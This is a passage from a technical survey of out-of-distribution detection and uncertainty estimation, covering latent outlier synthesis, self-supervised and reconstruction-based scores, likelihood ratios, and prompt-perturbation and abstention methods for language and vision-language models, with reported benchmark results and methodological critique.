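| Top-$K$ diffusion loss | 87.7 / 90.4 | 79.5 / 76.8 | 80.9 / 85.7 |

On CIFAR-10, the diffusion densities are competitive and far better than a simple Gaussian, which supports the idea that earlier density models were too crude. With 200 ImageNet classes, the full density performs close to chance on near-OOD images and worse than the simple Gaussian. KNN does well on the same representations, so the representations contain the necessary information. Järve and colleagues suspect that their diffusion model was too small for 200 classes. The diffusion model took almost 19 hours to train, while the simple Gaussian took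 less than a minute.

Järve and colleagues call the top-$K$ diffusion loss their most robust score. Adding the same amount to all five errors leaves the score unchanged, so it measures how clearly one class stands out from the others, much as the MSP does, rather than how familiar the image is. It therefore isn't evidence for latent density. Its AUROC was below that of the temperature-scaled MSP in all six comparisons, and the MSP doesn't require a diffusion model.

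### Outliers made in the latent space

Training on noise pictures or real outliers has a latent counterpart, in which one creates the outliers directly as latent vectors, without ever making a picture. Du and colleagues introduced the best-known method, virtual outlier synthesis (VOS), in 2022. It fits a Gaussian to the representations of each class, draws points $v$ from it and keeps the least likely ones,

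$$\mathcal N(v;\,\mu_c,\Sigma) < \delta.$$

Training then lowers a confidence score on these points and raises it on real pictures.

The outliers VOS generates lie close to the known classes. A ResNet-18's last representation has 512 dimensions, and under a Gaussian of that size a typical point is 22.6 standard deviations from the class mean. The most distant 1 in 10,000 points are at least about 25.3 standard deviations away, only 12% further out. VOS thus applies Hafner and colleagues' boundary hypothesis without finding the boundary in pixel space.

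Later methods choose the directions more deliberately. *Geometrically Constrained Outlier Synthesis* (2026) uses principal component analysis to find directions in which the training representations hardly vary, and places outliers along them. In the two-dimensional example, the point (2, 2) would be such an outlier, and training on it could correct the high confidence at the input (1, 5). *VMF-GOS* (2026) scales all representations to length 1 and models the classes as clusters on a sphere, with density

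$$p(z) = \sum_c \pi_c\,C_\kappa\,e^{\kappa\,\mu_c^\top z},$$

where $\pi_c$ is the share of class $c$ in the training data, $\mu_c$ its mean direction, $\kappa$ the tightness of the clusters and $C_\kappa$ a constant. It draws outliers from a ring of low density around each cluster, and draws equally many for rare and common classes. Without this balance, a class with few pictures might claim too much of the surrounding space.

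Latent outliers take little computation to produce and need no collection of unrelated photographs, but their value depends on the encoder. In the example, an outlier at (2, −1) would train the network to reject a representation that no input can produce. No latent outlier could teach the network to reject only the input (1, 2), because that input has the same representation as a familiar one. *Geometrically Constrained Outlier Synthesis* raises a similar objection to VOS, whose outliers may overlap with familiar data when the latent space separates the two poorly. A noise picture, by contrast, is always a possible input, and training on it can change the encoder.

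## Signals learned without labels

A classifier that only has to separate cats from dogs can discard everything else about a picture, which leads to feature collapse. Self-supervised training gives the network a task that needs no class labels, because the answer comes from the picture itself. In one kind of task, an algorithm alters the picture and the network must identify or undo the alteration. In another, the algorithm makes two altered copies, called views, and the network must give them similar representations.

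The network practises only on familiar pictures, so it may do worse on unfamiliar ones. Training on horses teaches it which way up a horse belongs, but not a ship. Failure at the task can therefore serve as a divergence signal. For two views $x'$ and $x''$ with representations $z'$ and $z''$, a simple measure of disagreement is

$$d(x) = 1 - \frac{z'^\top z''}{\lVert z'\rVert\,\lVert z''\rVert}.$$

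Representations of (3, 4) and (4, 3) give 0.04, while (3, 4) and (4, −3), which are at right angles, give 1.

A low $d$ does not guarantee that a picture is familiar. An encoder whose output is unaffected by crops and colour changes in any picture would give unfamiliar pictures as low a $d$ as familiar ones. An extreme case is an encoder that returns the same vector for every picture.

A single threshold on $d$ may also be stricter for some familiar pictures than for others. *Self-Supervised Learning from Structural Invariance* (Zhang, Ghaemi and colleagues, 2026) proves that the spread between paired representations must depend on the input when an encoder maps a flat space of underlying factors onto a sphere, as encoders with length-1 representations do. For example, if an encoder places a factor $u$ on a circle at the angle $2\arctan u$, changing $u$ by 0.1 gives a $d$ of 0.02 near $u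 = 0$ but only 0.0002 near $u = 3$.

Whether a large change in the network's response indicates a familiar or an unfamiliar input depends on the corruption. CoVer and AdaSCALE treat a large change as evidence that the input is unfamiliar. *Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection in Medical Imaging Using Multi-Exit Class Activation Maps* (Chen et al., 2025) instead suppresses the regions that support the predicted class and treats a large shift in the representation as evidence that the image is familiar, because the network was relying on those regions.

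### Predicting a rotation

In rotation prediction, an algorithm turns each picture by 0°, 90°, 180° or 270° and the network learns to name the turn. At test time the detector turns the new picture all four ways and adds up the probabilities of the correct answers:

$$g(x) = \sum_{r} p\bigl(r \mid R_r(x)\bigr)$$

Here $R_r(x)$ is the image $x$ rotated by $r$. Probabilities of 0.95, 0.90, 0.92 and 0.93 give a score of 3.70 out of 4, and probabilities of 0.60, 0.40, 0.45 and 0.55 give 2.00.

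Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues (2019) tested this on one-class detection in *Using Self-Supervised Learning Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty*. The network trains on one CIFAR-10 class, and the other nine count as unfamiliar. The MSP is useless here because a softmax over one class always returns 1. Their own version also shifts each picture horizontally and vertically, by eight pixels either way or not at all. Together with the four rotations, this gives 36 combinations, and the network predicts the rotation and both shifts. The table gives the AUROC in percent, averaged over the choice of known class.

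| Detector | CIFAR-10 | 30 ImageNet classes |
|---|---|---|
| One-class support vector machine on raw pixels | 58.8 | not reported |
| Classifier trained against real outliers | 87.3 | 56.1 |
| Rotation | 83.3 | 65.3 |
| Rotation and shifts | 90.1 | 77.9 |
| Rotation and shifts, with real outliers | 95.6 | not reported |

On CIFAR-10, the self-supervised network beat a classifier trained with real outliers, and combining the two worked best. The ImageNet comparison is less impressive because the classifier there was barely better than chance. Adding an attention mechanism and a further task of detecting whether the picture had been resized raised the ImageNet result to 85.7%.

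The results also varied by class, from 96.9% for cars to 77.5% for aeroplanes. One plausible reason is that aeroplanes can point in almost any direction in photographs, so the network may fail to identify the rotation even in familiar pictures.

Rotation prediction can also assist an ordinary classifier. Hendrycks and colleagues gave a CIFAR-10 classifier a second output that predicts the image's rotation, and added the rotation loss to a score based on class probabilities. (As printed, the class term rises with confidence while the rotation term rises with unfamiliarity, so one sign is probably a misprint.) Over eight sets of unfamiliar images, the average AUROC was 96.2%, compared with 91.4% for the MSP of an ordinary classifier. The FPR95 fell from 45% to 9% on textures, but only from 45.9% to 44.9% on CIFAR-100. Photographs of new objects usually have a recognisable top and bottom too,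 so a network can often predict the rotation without having seen the object before.

### Contrastive training and CSI

Contrastive training pulls the two views of a picture together and pushes different pictures apart. With cosine similarity $\mathrm{sim}$ and a temperature $\tau$, the loss for one view $x'$ is

$$-\log\frac{e^{\mathrm{sim}(z',\,z'')/\tau}}{e^{\mathrm{sim}(z',\,z'')/\tau}+\sum_{j} e^{\mathrm{sim}(z',\,z_j)/\tau}},$$

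where the $z_j$ are the representations of other pictures in the batch. If the similarity is 0.9 to the other view and 0.1 to each of two other pictures, the loss at $\tau = 0.5$ is 0.34. It would be 1.10 if all three similarities were equal. Pushing pictures apart also prevents the encoder from returning the same vector for everything.

Contrastive training requires a choice about which alterations leave a picture "the same". Tack, Mo and colleagues (2020), in *CSI* (contrasting shifted instances), tested each alteration both ways. They trained the network either to represent the altered copy like the original, as label-preserving training does, or to separate the two as if they were different pictures, much as noise methods treat altered inputs as stand-ins for unfamiliar ones. The table gives the one-class AUROC on CIFAR-10 in percent. Without any of these alterations, contrastive training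 with ordinary crops and colour changes reached 87.9%.

| Added alteration | Detectability | Treated as the same | Treated as different |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cutout | 79.5 | 84.3 | 88.5 |
| Edge filter | 69.2 | 85.0 | 88.3 |
| Gaussian noise | 74.4 | 85.5 | 89.3 |
| Blur | 76.0 | 88.0 | 89.2 |
| Shuffled blocks | 83.8 | 73.1 | 90.7 |
| Rotation | 85.2 | 76.5 | 94.3 |

"Detectability" is the AUROC of a network trained without the added alteration at telling altered images from originals. Rotation and shuffling were the easiest to detect. Training the network to ignore them hurt performance more than it did for any other alteration, and training it to recognize them helped the most. Blur and noise had much smaller effects in both cases.

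CSI also trains the network to name the turn. Its score has two parts, each averaged over the four turns and over random crops and colour changes. One part is the output for the correct turn. The other measures the representation,

$$\max_m\ \mathrm{sim}\bigl(z(x_m),\,z(x)\bigr)\cdot\lVert z(x)\rVert,$$

where the maximum runs over the training pictures $x_m$. It therefore combines closeness to the nearest training picture with the length of the representation, which contrastive training tends to increase for familiar pictures. The score does not use the disagreement $d$ between two views, although the training reduces it.

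CSI's gain doesn't come from better recognition of classes, since a linear classifier was 90.2% accurate on its representations and 90.5% accurate on those from plain contrastive training. The right alteration depends on the data. When Tack and colleagues used one collection of textures as the known data and another as the unfamiliar data, rotation made detection worse, because a rotated texture is still an ordinary texture, while Gaussian noise improved it.

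The method's labelled version treats each combination of class and rotation as a separate class during contrastive training. On CIFAR-10, it lowered the ECE from 6.4% with ordinary training to 4.4% and raised accuracy from 93.0% to 94.8%. As with AugMix, the gain in accuracy could explain most of the improvement in ECE. The evidence for better calibration is slightly stronger on 30 ImageNet classes, where the ECE fell from 3.1% with ordinary supervised contrastive training to 2.6% at nearly equal accuracy, though in a single run.

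Tack and colleagues also traced the artefacts in the resized LSUN images to a faulty resizing procedure. After they fixed the images, AUROC fell from 89.2% to 77.7% for rotation prediction and from 97.5% to 90.3% for CSI.

### Restoring masked or noisy inputs

A reconstruction detector damages a picture, has a network restore it and measures the error. The method assumes that a network trained only on familiar pictures will restore unfamiliar ones badly. When the damage is masking, the error should be measured only on the hidden parts, because the network can copy visible pixels whether or not the picture is familiar. *Diffusion-Based Multi-Class Normality for OOD Detection* (2026), which deals with authenticating printed anti-counterfeiting patterns, therefore hides the black squares of a checkerboard in one pass and the white squares in the next, and averages the two errors on the hidden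 squares.

For discrete data, *Masked Diffusion Modeling for Anomaly Detection* (2026) hides different shares of the input and scores the surprisal of the hidden entries, $-\log p(x_j \mid \text{visible entries})$. An entry the model gives a probability of 0.5 contributes 0.7, and one with a probability of 0.01 contributes 4.6.

The best amount of masking depends on the purpose. Masked autoencoders usually hide 75% of an image to learn useful representations, but *Identifying the Unknown* (2026), on robots that handle unknown objects, reports better results with 0% to 30%. Its network is also trained to mark and remove pasted-in objects, so the finding may not apply to reconstruction error alone.

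Diffusion models learn to remove noise, so they suit this kind of test. With a denoiser $D$ and Gaussian noise $\varepsilon$, the score is

$$s(x) = \mathbb{E}_\varepsilon\,\lVert D(\alpha x + \beta\varepsilon) - x\rVert^2,$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set the proportions of picture and noise. One denoising step is enough to compute an error. *Beyond Penalization* (2026) uses this approach to find unfamiliar actions in reinforcement learning and argues for several noise levels instead of one, since each level removes a different amount of information.

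A low error may only mean that a picture is easy to denoise. Javid, Shoushtari and González-Prelcic (2026), in *DUO*, make this precise by splitting the difference in average error between new and known pictures into two parts:

$$\bar s_{\text{new}} - \bar s_{\text{known}} = \bigl(U_{\text{new}} - U_{\text{known}}\bigr) + \mathbb{E}_{\text{new}}\lVert D_{\text{known}} - D_{\text{new}}\rVert^2$$

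$D_{\text{known}}$ and $D_{\text{new}}$ are the best possible denoisers for known and new pictures, and $U_{\text{known}}$ and $U_{\text{new}}$ are their unavoidable errors. The detector uses $D_{\text{known}}$ on every picture. The last term is never negative and helps detection, but the first term can be negative and outweigh it.

Suppose the pixels of known pictures vary independently around 0 with variance 1, and the detector adds noise of variance 1. The best denoiser halves every noisy value, leaving an average error of 0.5 per pixel. A grey picture with every pixel at 0 would practically never occur among the known ones, yet its error is only 0.25. In the formula, the unavoidable error falls by 0.5 and the mismatch adds back 0.25. The detector would therefore rate the grey picture as more familiar than nearly all real ones, and better training would not help because the denoiser is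 already optimal.

DUO also measures how strongly an intermediate layer of the same diffusion model responds to small changes in random directions, made after noise is added to the picture. It standardizes this sensitivity and the reconstruction error on familiar pictures, then takes their weighted average. To choose the layer, Javid and colleagues use turned and flipped familiar pictures as substitutes for unfamiliar ones, much as CSI does in training. When a model trained on faces was tested on house numbers, the reconstruction errors for faces and house numbers overlapped substantially, and adding sensitivity separated them better. Over 12 pairs of data sets, Javid and colleagues report an average AUROC about 6 points above that of the strongest earlier method.

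### Likelihood ratios with perturbed training data

A generative model can also assign a probability to the whole input, but simple inputs often get higher probabilities than familiar ones, as with the density models of the previous section. *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Ren, Liu and colleagues, 2019) traces the problem to background statistics. For pictures of clothing and digits, the probability depended heavily on the number of black pixels. For bacterial DNA, it depended on the share of the letters G and C, which varies widely between bacteria.

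Their remedy uses two models with the same architecture. One trains on clean data. The other trains on data in which an algorithm has replaced some of the pixels or letters at random, usually 10% to 20% of them. The replacements destroy meaningful patterns but leave much of the background, so the ratio of the two probabilities should cancel the background:

$$\mathrm{LLR}(x) = \log p_{\text{clean}}(x) - \log p_{\text{perturbed}}(x)$$

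Suppose the clean model gives a familiar sequence a log-probability of −100 for its background and −20 for its meaningful patterns, a total of −120. It gives an unfamiliar sequence −80 and −35, a total of −115, so the unfamiliar sequence scores higher. If the second model gives the same background values but −36 for each sequence's patterns, subtracting its totals from the clean model's gives log-ratios of 16 for the familiar sequence and 1 for the unfamiliar one, so the familiar sequence now scores higher.

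The ratio raised the AUROC from 9% to 99% for detecting digits with a model trained on clothing pictures, and from 10% to 93% for detecting house numbers with a model trained on CIFAR-10. A more realistic test treated ten classes of bacteria discovered before 2011 as known and 60 classes discovered after 2016 as unfamiliar. There the ratio raised the AUROC from 63% to 76%, while an ensemble of 20 classifiers reached 70%. The Mahalanobis distance reached 94% on clothing and digits but only 53% on the bacteria.

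The method needs careful tuning. Ren and colleagues chose the replacement rate using other unfamiliar data, such as bacteria discovered between 2011 and 2016. *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models* (2019) criticizes the method for requiring both models to capture the background equally well and for having two settings to tune, the replacement rate and a penalty on the weights. *Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection on Deep Probabilistic Generative Models* (2021) reports that no perturbation worked on all the data sets tried. This fits the CSI result on textures, since a perturbation is useful only if it destroys what makes the known data distinctive.

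### Representation uncertainty and errors

All of these scores aim at unfamiliar inputs, but a self-supervised network can also provide some information about a classifier's errors on familiar pictures before anyone trains the classifier. In Nakamura, Okada and Taniguchi (2022), in *Representation Uncertainty in Self-Supervised Learning as Variational Inference*, the network predicts the representation of one view from the other, together with a concentration $\kappa$ that expresses how precise the prediction is. The predicted density is

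$$p(z) = C(\kappa)\,(1+\mu^\top z)^{\kappa},$$

where $\mu$ is the predicted direction, $z$ the other view's representation and $C(\kappa)$ a normalizing constant. A high $\kappa$ lowers the loss only if the two agree closely, so the network learns to lower $\kappa$ for pictures whose views are hard to predict from each other. At test time it reads $\kappa$ from a single uncorrupted picture.

Nakamura and colleagues used $\kappa$ to predict which pictures from 100 ImageNet classes a classifier would get right. The AUROC was 72% for a linear classifier on the representations and 76% for a nearest-neighbour classifier. They also tested DINO, a self-supervised method that outputs a probability distribution over unnamed categories. The entropy of that distribution predicted errors with an AUROC of 67%. The DINO network trained for 200 passes through the data and the network used for $\kappa$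 trained for 500, so the difference in AUROC may not come from the method.

These signals beat chance, but class confidence probably does much better. In Yan and Weng's tests, the MSP of an ordinary ResNet-50 detected errors on full ImageNet with an AUROC of 86%. Nakamura and colleagues don't report the MSP of their own classifiers, which would be the fair comparison. Learning $\kappa$ also lowered the linear classifier's accuracy to 77.5%, from 81.6% with the same method without $\kappa$.

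Corrupting the picture changed $\kappa$ only slightly. Blur lowered its mean from 853 to 836, a small drop compared with its standard deviation of about 144 between pictures. Random crops lowered the mean to 812, and the crops with low values had often lost the main object. Training on altered views may explain the weak response, as it may for the test-time probes.

Vahidi, Schoßer and colleagues (2023), in *Probabilistic Self-supervised Learning via Scoring Rules Minimization*, have one network predict a normal distribution for the representation $z''$ that a second network computes from the other view. Their loss reweights the two terms of the energy score,

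$$2\,\mathbb{E}\lVert z_j - z''\rVert - \mathbb{E}\lVert z_j - z_k\rVert,$$

where $z_j$ and $z_k$ are independent draws from the prediction. In one dimension, a prediction that misses by 3 scores 5.9 if its standard deviation is 0.1 and 4.9 if it is 1. An exact prediction scores 0.05 and 0.47 (lower is better), so the network benefits from a wide distribution only when it is likely to miss.

A linear classifier trained on the representations had an ECE of 0.6% on ImageNet, compared with 1.5% for DINO, and an accuracy of 78.4%, compared with 76.8%. Because this classifier was trained with labels, its ECE shows how well calibrated a classifier built on the representations can be, not whether the predicted spread is calibrated. Vahidi and colleagues report that the method detects new classes about as well as iBOT, a self-supervised method that does not predict distributions.

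### Class confidence, representation or reconstruction

Most of these signals are built from corrupted inputs: rotated, cropped, masked or noisy copies, or a perturbed training set. Comparing "self-supervision" with "input corruption" therefore makes little sense. It is more useful to hold the network and the corruption fixed and compare what a detector could measure after the corruption.

CSI compared two scores on the same trained network. The representation score had a one-class AUROC of 93.3%, the rotation-prediction score 93.8%, and the two combined 94.3%. The choice of score thus mattered much less than how the network had been trained. A comparison across ResNet-18 networks, with all of CIFAR-10 as the known data, supports the same conclusion. The figures are AUROC in percent.

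| Training and score | CIFAR-100 | House numbers | Repaired LSUN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier, MSP | 85.8 | 88.6 | 87.5 |
| CSI with labels, MSP | 90.5 | 96.5 | 92.1 |
| CSI with labels, MSP averaged over four turns | 92.2 | 97.9 | 93.5 |
| CSI without labels, representation and rotation | 89.2 | 99.8 | 90.3 |

The network trained without labels beat the ordinary classifier on all three sets. When the classifier also had CSI training, its maximum softmax probability (MSP) did better than the label-free network on the two sets of photographs and worse on house numbers. Labels and class confidence therefore still help detect unfamiliar images that resemble the known ones.

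DUO compares reconstruction with internal sensitivity on one diffusion model, but it cannot compare either with class confidence because the model has no classes. Ren and colleagues trained classifiers on the same perturbed data, either treating it as an extra class or using equal class probabilities as its target. The extra-class and equal-probability classifiers reached 88% and 90% on clothing and digits, against 99% for the likelihood ratio, and 65% and 67% on bacteria, against 76%. The classifiers were small convolutional networks and the generative models had other architectures, so the type of network may explain part of the difference.

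None of these three studies measures class confidence, representation and reconstruction on the same network. *Towards Sustainable Universal Deepfake Detection with Frequency-Domain Masking* (2025) cites an argument by Li and colleagues that training on reconstruction prepares a network for OOD detection better than training on recognition. That argument does not address which score to compute after training. A direct test would give one encoder both a class output and a decoder, and show it the same masked copies of each picture. It would then compare the fall in class confidence, the shift in the representation and the reconstruction error, separately for misclassified pictures of known classes and for pictures of new classes.

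## Language and vision-language models

A language model generates text by assigning a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), picking one and repeating. A vision-language model does the same but also takes images as input. Neither has a fixed list of classes, so there is no single top class probability, and the same answer can be worded in many ways. Many commercial models also return only text, without probabilities or gradients. For their users, changing the input and comparing the answers is one of the few ways to get a confidence score.

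### When a changed question has a different answer

Engineers can corrupt a question by rewording it, adding meaningless tokens such as extra question marks, or deleting, swapping or replacing words. They can also remove evidence, such as the passage that contains the answer. They can blur a picture or cover part of it.

Disagreement between a model's answers to the original and corrupted inputs indicates uncertainty only if the corruption leaves the right answer unchanged. A little blur rarely changes what a photograph shows, but changing one or two words can reverse the meaning of a question. *SPUQ* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses the question "Will Jay-Z reach the age of 60 before Kendrick Lamar?" The right answer is yes, because Jay-Z is older, but swapping the two names changes it to no. A model that gets both versions right therefore gives different answers, while a model that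 answers "no" both times is consistent but wrong about the original.

*Enhancing Assessment of Self-Consistency in LLM Explanations using Perturbation Strength* (2026) used a language model to grade how strongly each edit changed a text, and found that stronger edits generally flipped more answers. The paper therefore separates robust consistency, where a model should keep its answer after a trivial edit, from responsive consistency, where it may have to change its answer after a strong one.

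### Self-consistency

The main rival to input corruption is self-consistency, which leaves the question alone. The system asks it $k$ times, with random choices between tokens, and uses the share of answers $y_i$ that agree with the chosen answer $y$:

$$g(x) = \frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k}\mathbb{1}[y_i = y]$$

If the answer is a single token, the share of samples that agree on it only estimates the token's probability. A model that gives "no" a probability of 0.97 will repeat it in about 97 of 100 samples, whether or not it is correct. Sampling can add information when the model reasons before answering, because different chains of reasoning may lead to different answers. *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* (2025) found that self-consistency beat both stated confidence and a score based on token probabilities in ECE and AUROC. It tested two models on two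 sets of mathematics problems and one set of factual questions.

Self-consistency fails to detect errors that a model repeats across samples. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) tested two models, using only answers to which the model gave a probability of at least 0.95. Self-consistency detected errors in these answers with an AUROC of 52% to 54%, close to chance, while the entropy of the final layer's token probabilities reached 69% and 73% on the same models. In *SCOPE* (2026), where language models judged which of two texts was better, self-consistency was at or below chance in five of six comparisons.

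One way to catch a wrong answer that a model gives consistently is to ask other models, as an ensemble does. In *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026) found that when each model's own answers were consistent, different models disagreed more on wrong answers than on correct ones. Rewording the question may also expose such errors, and it needs only one model.

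### Rewording the question

SPUQ (sampling with perturbation for uncertainty quantification) asks the original question $x_0$ and several altered versions $x_i$, then measures how similar the answers are to the original answer $y_0$:

$$g(x_0) = \frac{\sum_i w_i\,s(y_0,y_i)}{\sum_i w_i}$$

Here $s$ is a similarity between 0 and 1, and the weight $w_i$ is the similarity of the altered question to the original, so a poor paraphrase counts for less. In the Jay-Z example, GPT-3 gave the wrong answer, "no", with a likelihood of 92%. It also answered "no" to two of four paraphrases and "yes" to the other two. With equal weights, the score is 0.5. If the paraphrases answered "no" each have a weight of 0.9 and the other two each have a weight of 0.6, the score is 0.6.

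Gao and colleagues tested five models, including GPT-3, GPT-4 and PaLM 2, and report that SPUQ halved the ECE on average. Paraphrasing was usually the best way to alter the question, and the benefit levelled off at about five altered versions. SPUQ could also raise the temperature, which makes the choice of tokens more random, and this lowered the ECE too. The improvement over ordinary sampling was therefore not due to rewording alone.

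A more recent benchmark compares repeated sampling and rewording on more equal terms, with five answers for each method. *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) tested 24 methods that use only a model's text, on models including DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5-mini. The table gives the AUROC for detecting errors in percent, averaged over four models, on general knowledge (TriviaQA), questions that combine several facts (HotpotQA) and conversations about a passage (CoQA).

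| Method | TriviaQA | HotpotQA | CoQA | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy, same question | 76.8 | 78.2 | 73.3 | 76.1 |
| SelfCheckGPT, same question | 78.2 | 80.3 | 76.3 | 78.3 |
| SPUQ, reworded questions | 80.3 | 79.6 | 72.8 | 77.6 |
| Inverse-Entropy, reworded questions | 79.9 | 76.2 | 70.6 | 75.6 |
| Stated probabilities, one call | 77.1 | 78.9 | 75.4 | 77.1 |
| Stated probabilities, five calls | 84.0 | 84.1 | 79.5 | 82.5 |

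Semantic entropy groups the answers by meaning and computes the entropy of the group sizes. SelfCheckGPT checks whether the other samples support the answer. In the last two rows, the model lists several candidate answers and divides a probability of 1 among them and "none of the above".

On average, rewording a question did about as well as repeating it, with better results on general knowledge and worse results on conversations. A plausible reason for the worse results is that a follow-up such as "Who did she meet?" depends on what came before, so a paraphrase can easily change what it asks. With the same number of calls, asking for probabilities over several candidates worked better than either method. The answers ranked in those two rows differ slightly from those in the others, but accuracy differed by less than a point, too little to explain a gap of four points or more.

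### Blurring the picture and rewording the question

Zhang, Zhang and Zheng (2024), in *VL-Uncertainty*, corrupt both parts of a vision-language model's input:

1. Blur the picture at five increasing strengths.
2. Have a small language model reword the question five times, with increasing freedom.
3. Pair the mildest blur with the mildest rewording, and so on, and ask the model all five pairs.
4. Group the five answers by meaning and compute the entropy of the group sizes.
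5. Reject the model's original answer if the entropy exceeds 1.

With natural logarithms, five answers split into groups of three, one and one have an entropy of 0.95, which passes, while groups of two, two and one have an entropy of 1.05, which fails. If only two answers are possible, as in a yes-or-no question, the entropy of five answers can never exceed the threshold, so the method accepts every answer.

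The method beat semantic entropy without corruption on all ten models and all four benchmarks. On MM-Vet, a set of 218 open questions, the share of answers it correctly accepted or rejected was 6.5 points higher on average. On ScienceQA, a set of school science questions, the typical gain was under two points. Corruption tends to make the answers more varied, and both methods used the same threshold, so the method with corruption probably rejected more answers. If a model is usually wrong, rejecting more answers is enough to raise the share of correct decisions. An AUROC would show whether the ranking of answers by uncertainty also improved, but Zhang and colleagues report only accuracy at this threshold.

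Another comparison tested different corruptions on MM-Vet with one model, LLaVA-1.5-7B. The figures are the percentage of correct decisions. Image corruptions other than blurring were paired with reworded questions, and text changes other than rewording were paired with blurred images.

| Corruption | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| None | 72.5 |
| Rewording only | 74.3 |
| Blur only | 77.1 |
| Blur and rewording | 82.1 |
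| Gaussian noise in place of blur | 73.9 |
| Changed contrast in place of blur | 71.6 |
| Erased square in place of blur | 64.7 |
| Deleted word in place of rewording | 70.6 |
| Inserted word in place of rewording | 67.4 |

Erasing part of the picture or inserting a random word can change the right answer, and both made the method perform worse than it did without corruption. This supports the idea that a corruption needs to preserve meaning. But changing the contrast preserves meaning, as blur does, and didn't help, so some other property of blur must matter. Blur also worked better than Gaussian noise in the tests of CoVer on CLIP.

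The advantage of the best setting is probably overstated, because the chosen settings are the best of many tried on the same 218 questions, and each figure has a standard error of nearly three points. Other ranges of blur gave 74% to 76%, and a larger rewording model gave 73%, compared with 82% for the chosen model.

### Spread across prompts as an abstention signal

When a model's token probabilities are available, researchers can directly compare its scores under different wordings. In *Prompt-Induced Score Variance in Zero-Shot Binary Vision-Language Safety Classification*, Weng, Li and Martin (2026) asked seven vision-language models whether an input was unsafe (U) or safe (S), using 15 instructions with the same meaning. They recorded the probability that the answer's first token was "U". The standard deviation of this probability across instructions, averaged over inputs, ranged from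 0.16 to 0.30 depending on the model and the benchmark.

A large spread did indicate trouble. For one model, Qwen3-VL-4B, the error rate on one benchmark was 15% in the tenth of inputs with the least spread and 51% in the tenth with the most. To test whether spread is also the best reason to abstain, Weng and colleagues fixed the prediction as the mean $\mu$ of the 15 probabilities and compared three signals:

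- the standard deviation $\sigma$ across prompts
- the entropy of the mean
- the margin of one selected prompt, which is how far its probability lies from 0.5

When error rates were averaged over coverage levels from 50% to 100%, entropy had the lowest rate in 11 of 14 pairings of model and benchmark, spread in two and margin in one. Between 90% and 100% coverage, entropy had the lowest rate in nine pairings and spread in five. The margin of a single prompt was best for keeping the accepted predictions well calibrated. Spread was not the sole leader on any of ten measures. These win counts don't show how large the differences were.

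An identity helps explain why entropy does better:

$$\mu(1-\mu) = \sigma^2 + \frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k(1-p_k)$$

Entropy ranks inputs in the same order as the left side, so it reflects both the disagreement between the $K$ prompts, $\sigma^2$, and the average ambiguity within each prompt. Suppose all 15 prompts give one input a probability of 0.5. The spread is zero, although the prediction is maximally uncertain. For another input, 12 prompts give 0.9 and three give 0.1, so the mean is 0.74 and the spread is 0.32. Ranking by spread would reject the second input before the first, and ranking by entropy would do the reverse.

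Averaging also made the probabilities more reliable. The mean had a lower average $-\log p_y$ than the best single prompt in 13 of 14 pairings. But with labelled examples, choosing and recalibrating one prompt gave a lower ECE on the same benchmark (4.2%) than the plain mean (10.9%) or a recalibrated mean (4.9%). On the other benchmark, without refitting, the recalibrated mean had the lowest ECE, at 9.7% against 13.3% for the single prompt.

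Thresholds transferred poorly between the benchmarks. A threshold that wrongly flagged about 5% of safe inputs in the first benchmark's training data wrongly flagged 17% of safe inputs in the second benchmark and caught only 41% of the unsafe ones.

### Teaching a model to decline

Corrupted inputs can also be used to train a model to abstain. An engineer covers the sign in a photograph, or deletes the passage with the answer, and trains the model to reply "I don't know". The trained model may still give some wrong answers, and it may also withhold right ones. The second mistake is likely with text, because the model may have learned the answer in earlier training. If the deleted passage says that Paris is the capital of France, for example, the new target teaches the model to refuse a question it can answer. The engineer therefore needs to check, for each example, what the model answers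 without the evidence.

Asaria, Salomone and Gandhi (2026), in *Can a Model Catch Its Own Hallucinations for Free?*, choose the questions to refuse without corruption or correctness labels. They compute the average log-probability that the model assigns to the $m$ tokens $t_i$ of its own answer to a question $q$,

$$s(q) = \frac1m\sum_{i=1}^{m}\log p(t_i\mid q, t_{<i}),$$

where $t_{<i}$ are the earlier tokens of the answer. Questions with the lowest scores get the target "I'm not sure", and the others keep the model's own answer. Before training, the score separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 73% to 86% on six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters.

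The comparison method uses the same training but selects the questions the model answered wrong as the ones to refuse. The table gives percentages for 700 short factual questions. The last column is calculated from the others, assuming the original model answered every question and training changed only which questions it refuses.

| Model | Errors before training | Coverage, without labels | Errors among answers, without labels | Errors among answers, with labels | Right answers withheld, without labels |
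|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 70.7 | 19 | 38.5 | 40.0 | 18 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 59.4 | 28 | 17.1 | 21.1 | 17 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 44.5 | 38 | 16.4 | 14.9 | 24 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 75.9 | 8 | 28.6 | 31.6 | 18 |
| Qwen3-4B | 66.0 | 9 | 18.5 | 21.8 | 27 |
| Qwen3-8B | 57.9 | 19 | 17.9 | 20.8 | 27 |

Asaria and colleagues found no statistically detectable difference between the two methods, but this does not show that the methods are equal. Each model had one training run, and coverage matched only approximately.

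Both methods reach low error rates by refusing most questions. Without labels, the 8-billion-parameter Llama gives wrong answers to only 6% of all questions but withholds right answers to 24%. Across the table, the method prevents between 1.6 and 4 errors for each right answer it withholds. Asaria and colleagues cite a ratio of about seven, which must come from a different threshold. Their finding that 36% of all questions got confident wrong answers must also come from a different threshold, since no model answers more than about 7% of questions wrongly at the coverages in the table.

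The method's main weakness is that it trains the model to repeat those confident errors. Evidence removal could in principle expose some of them by showing that the model gives the same answer whether or not the picture or passage supports it. A fair test would compare the two kinds of training at equal coverage and count both kinds of mistake. It should also include the simplest alternative, leaving the model untrained and refusing whenever $s(q)$ falls below a threshold.

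### Probes for text-reading errors

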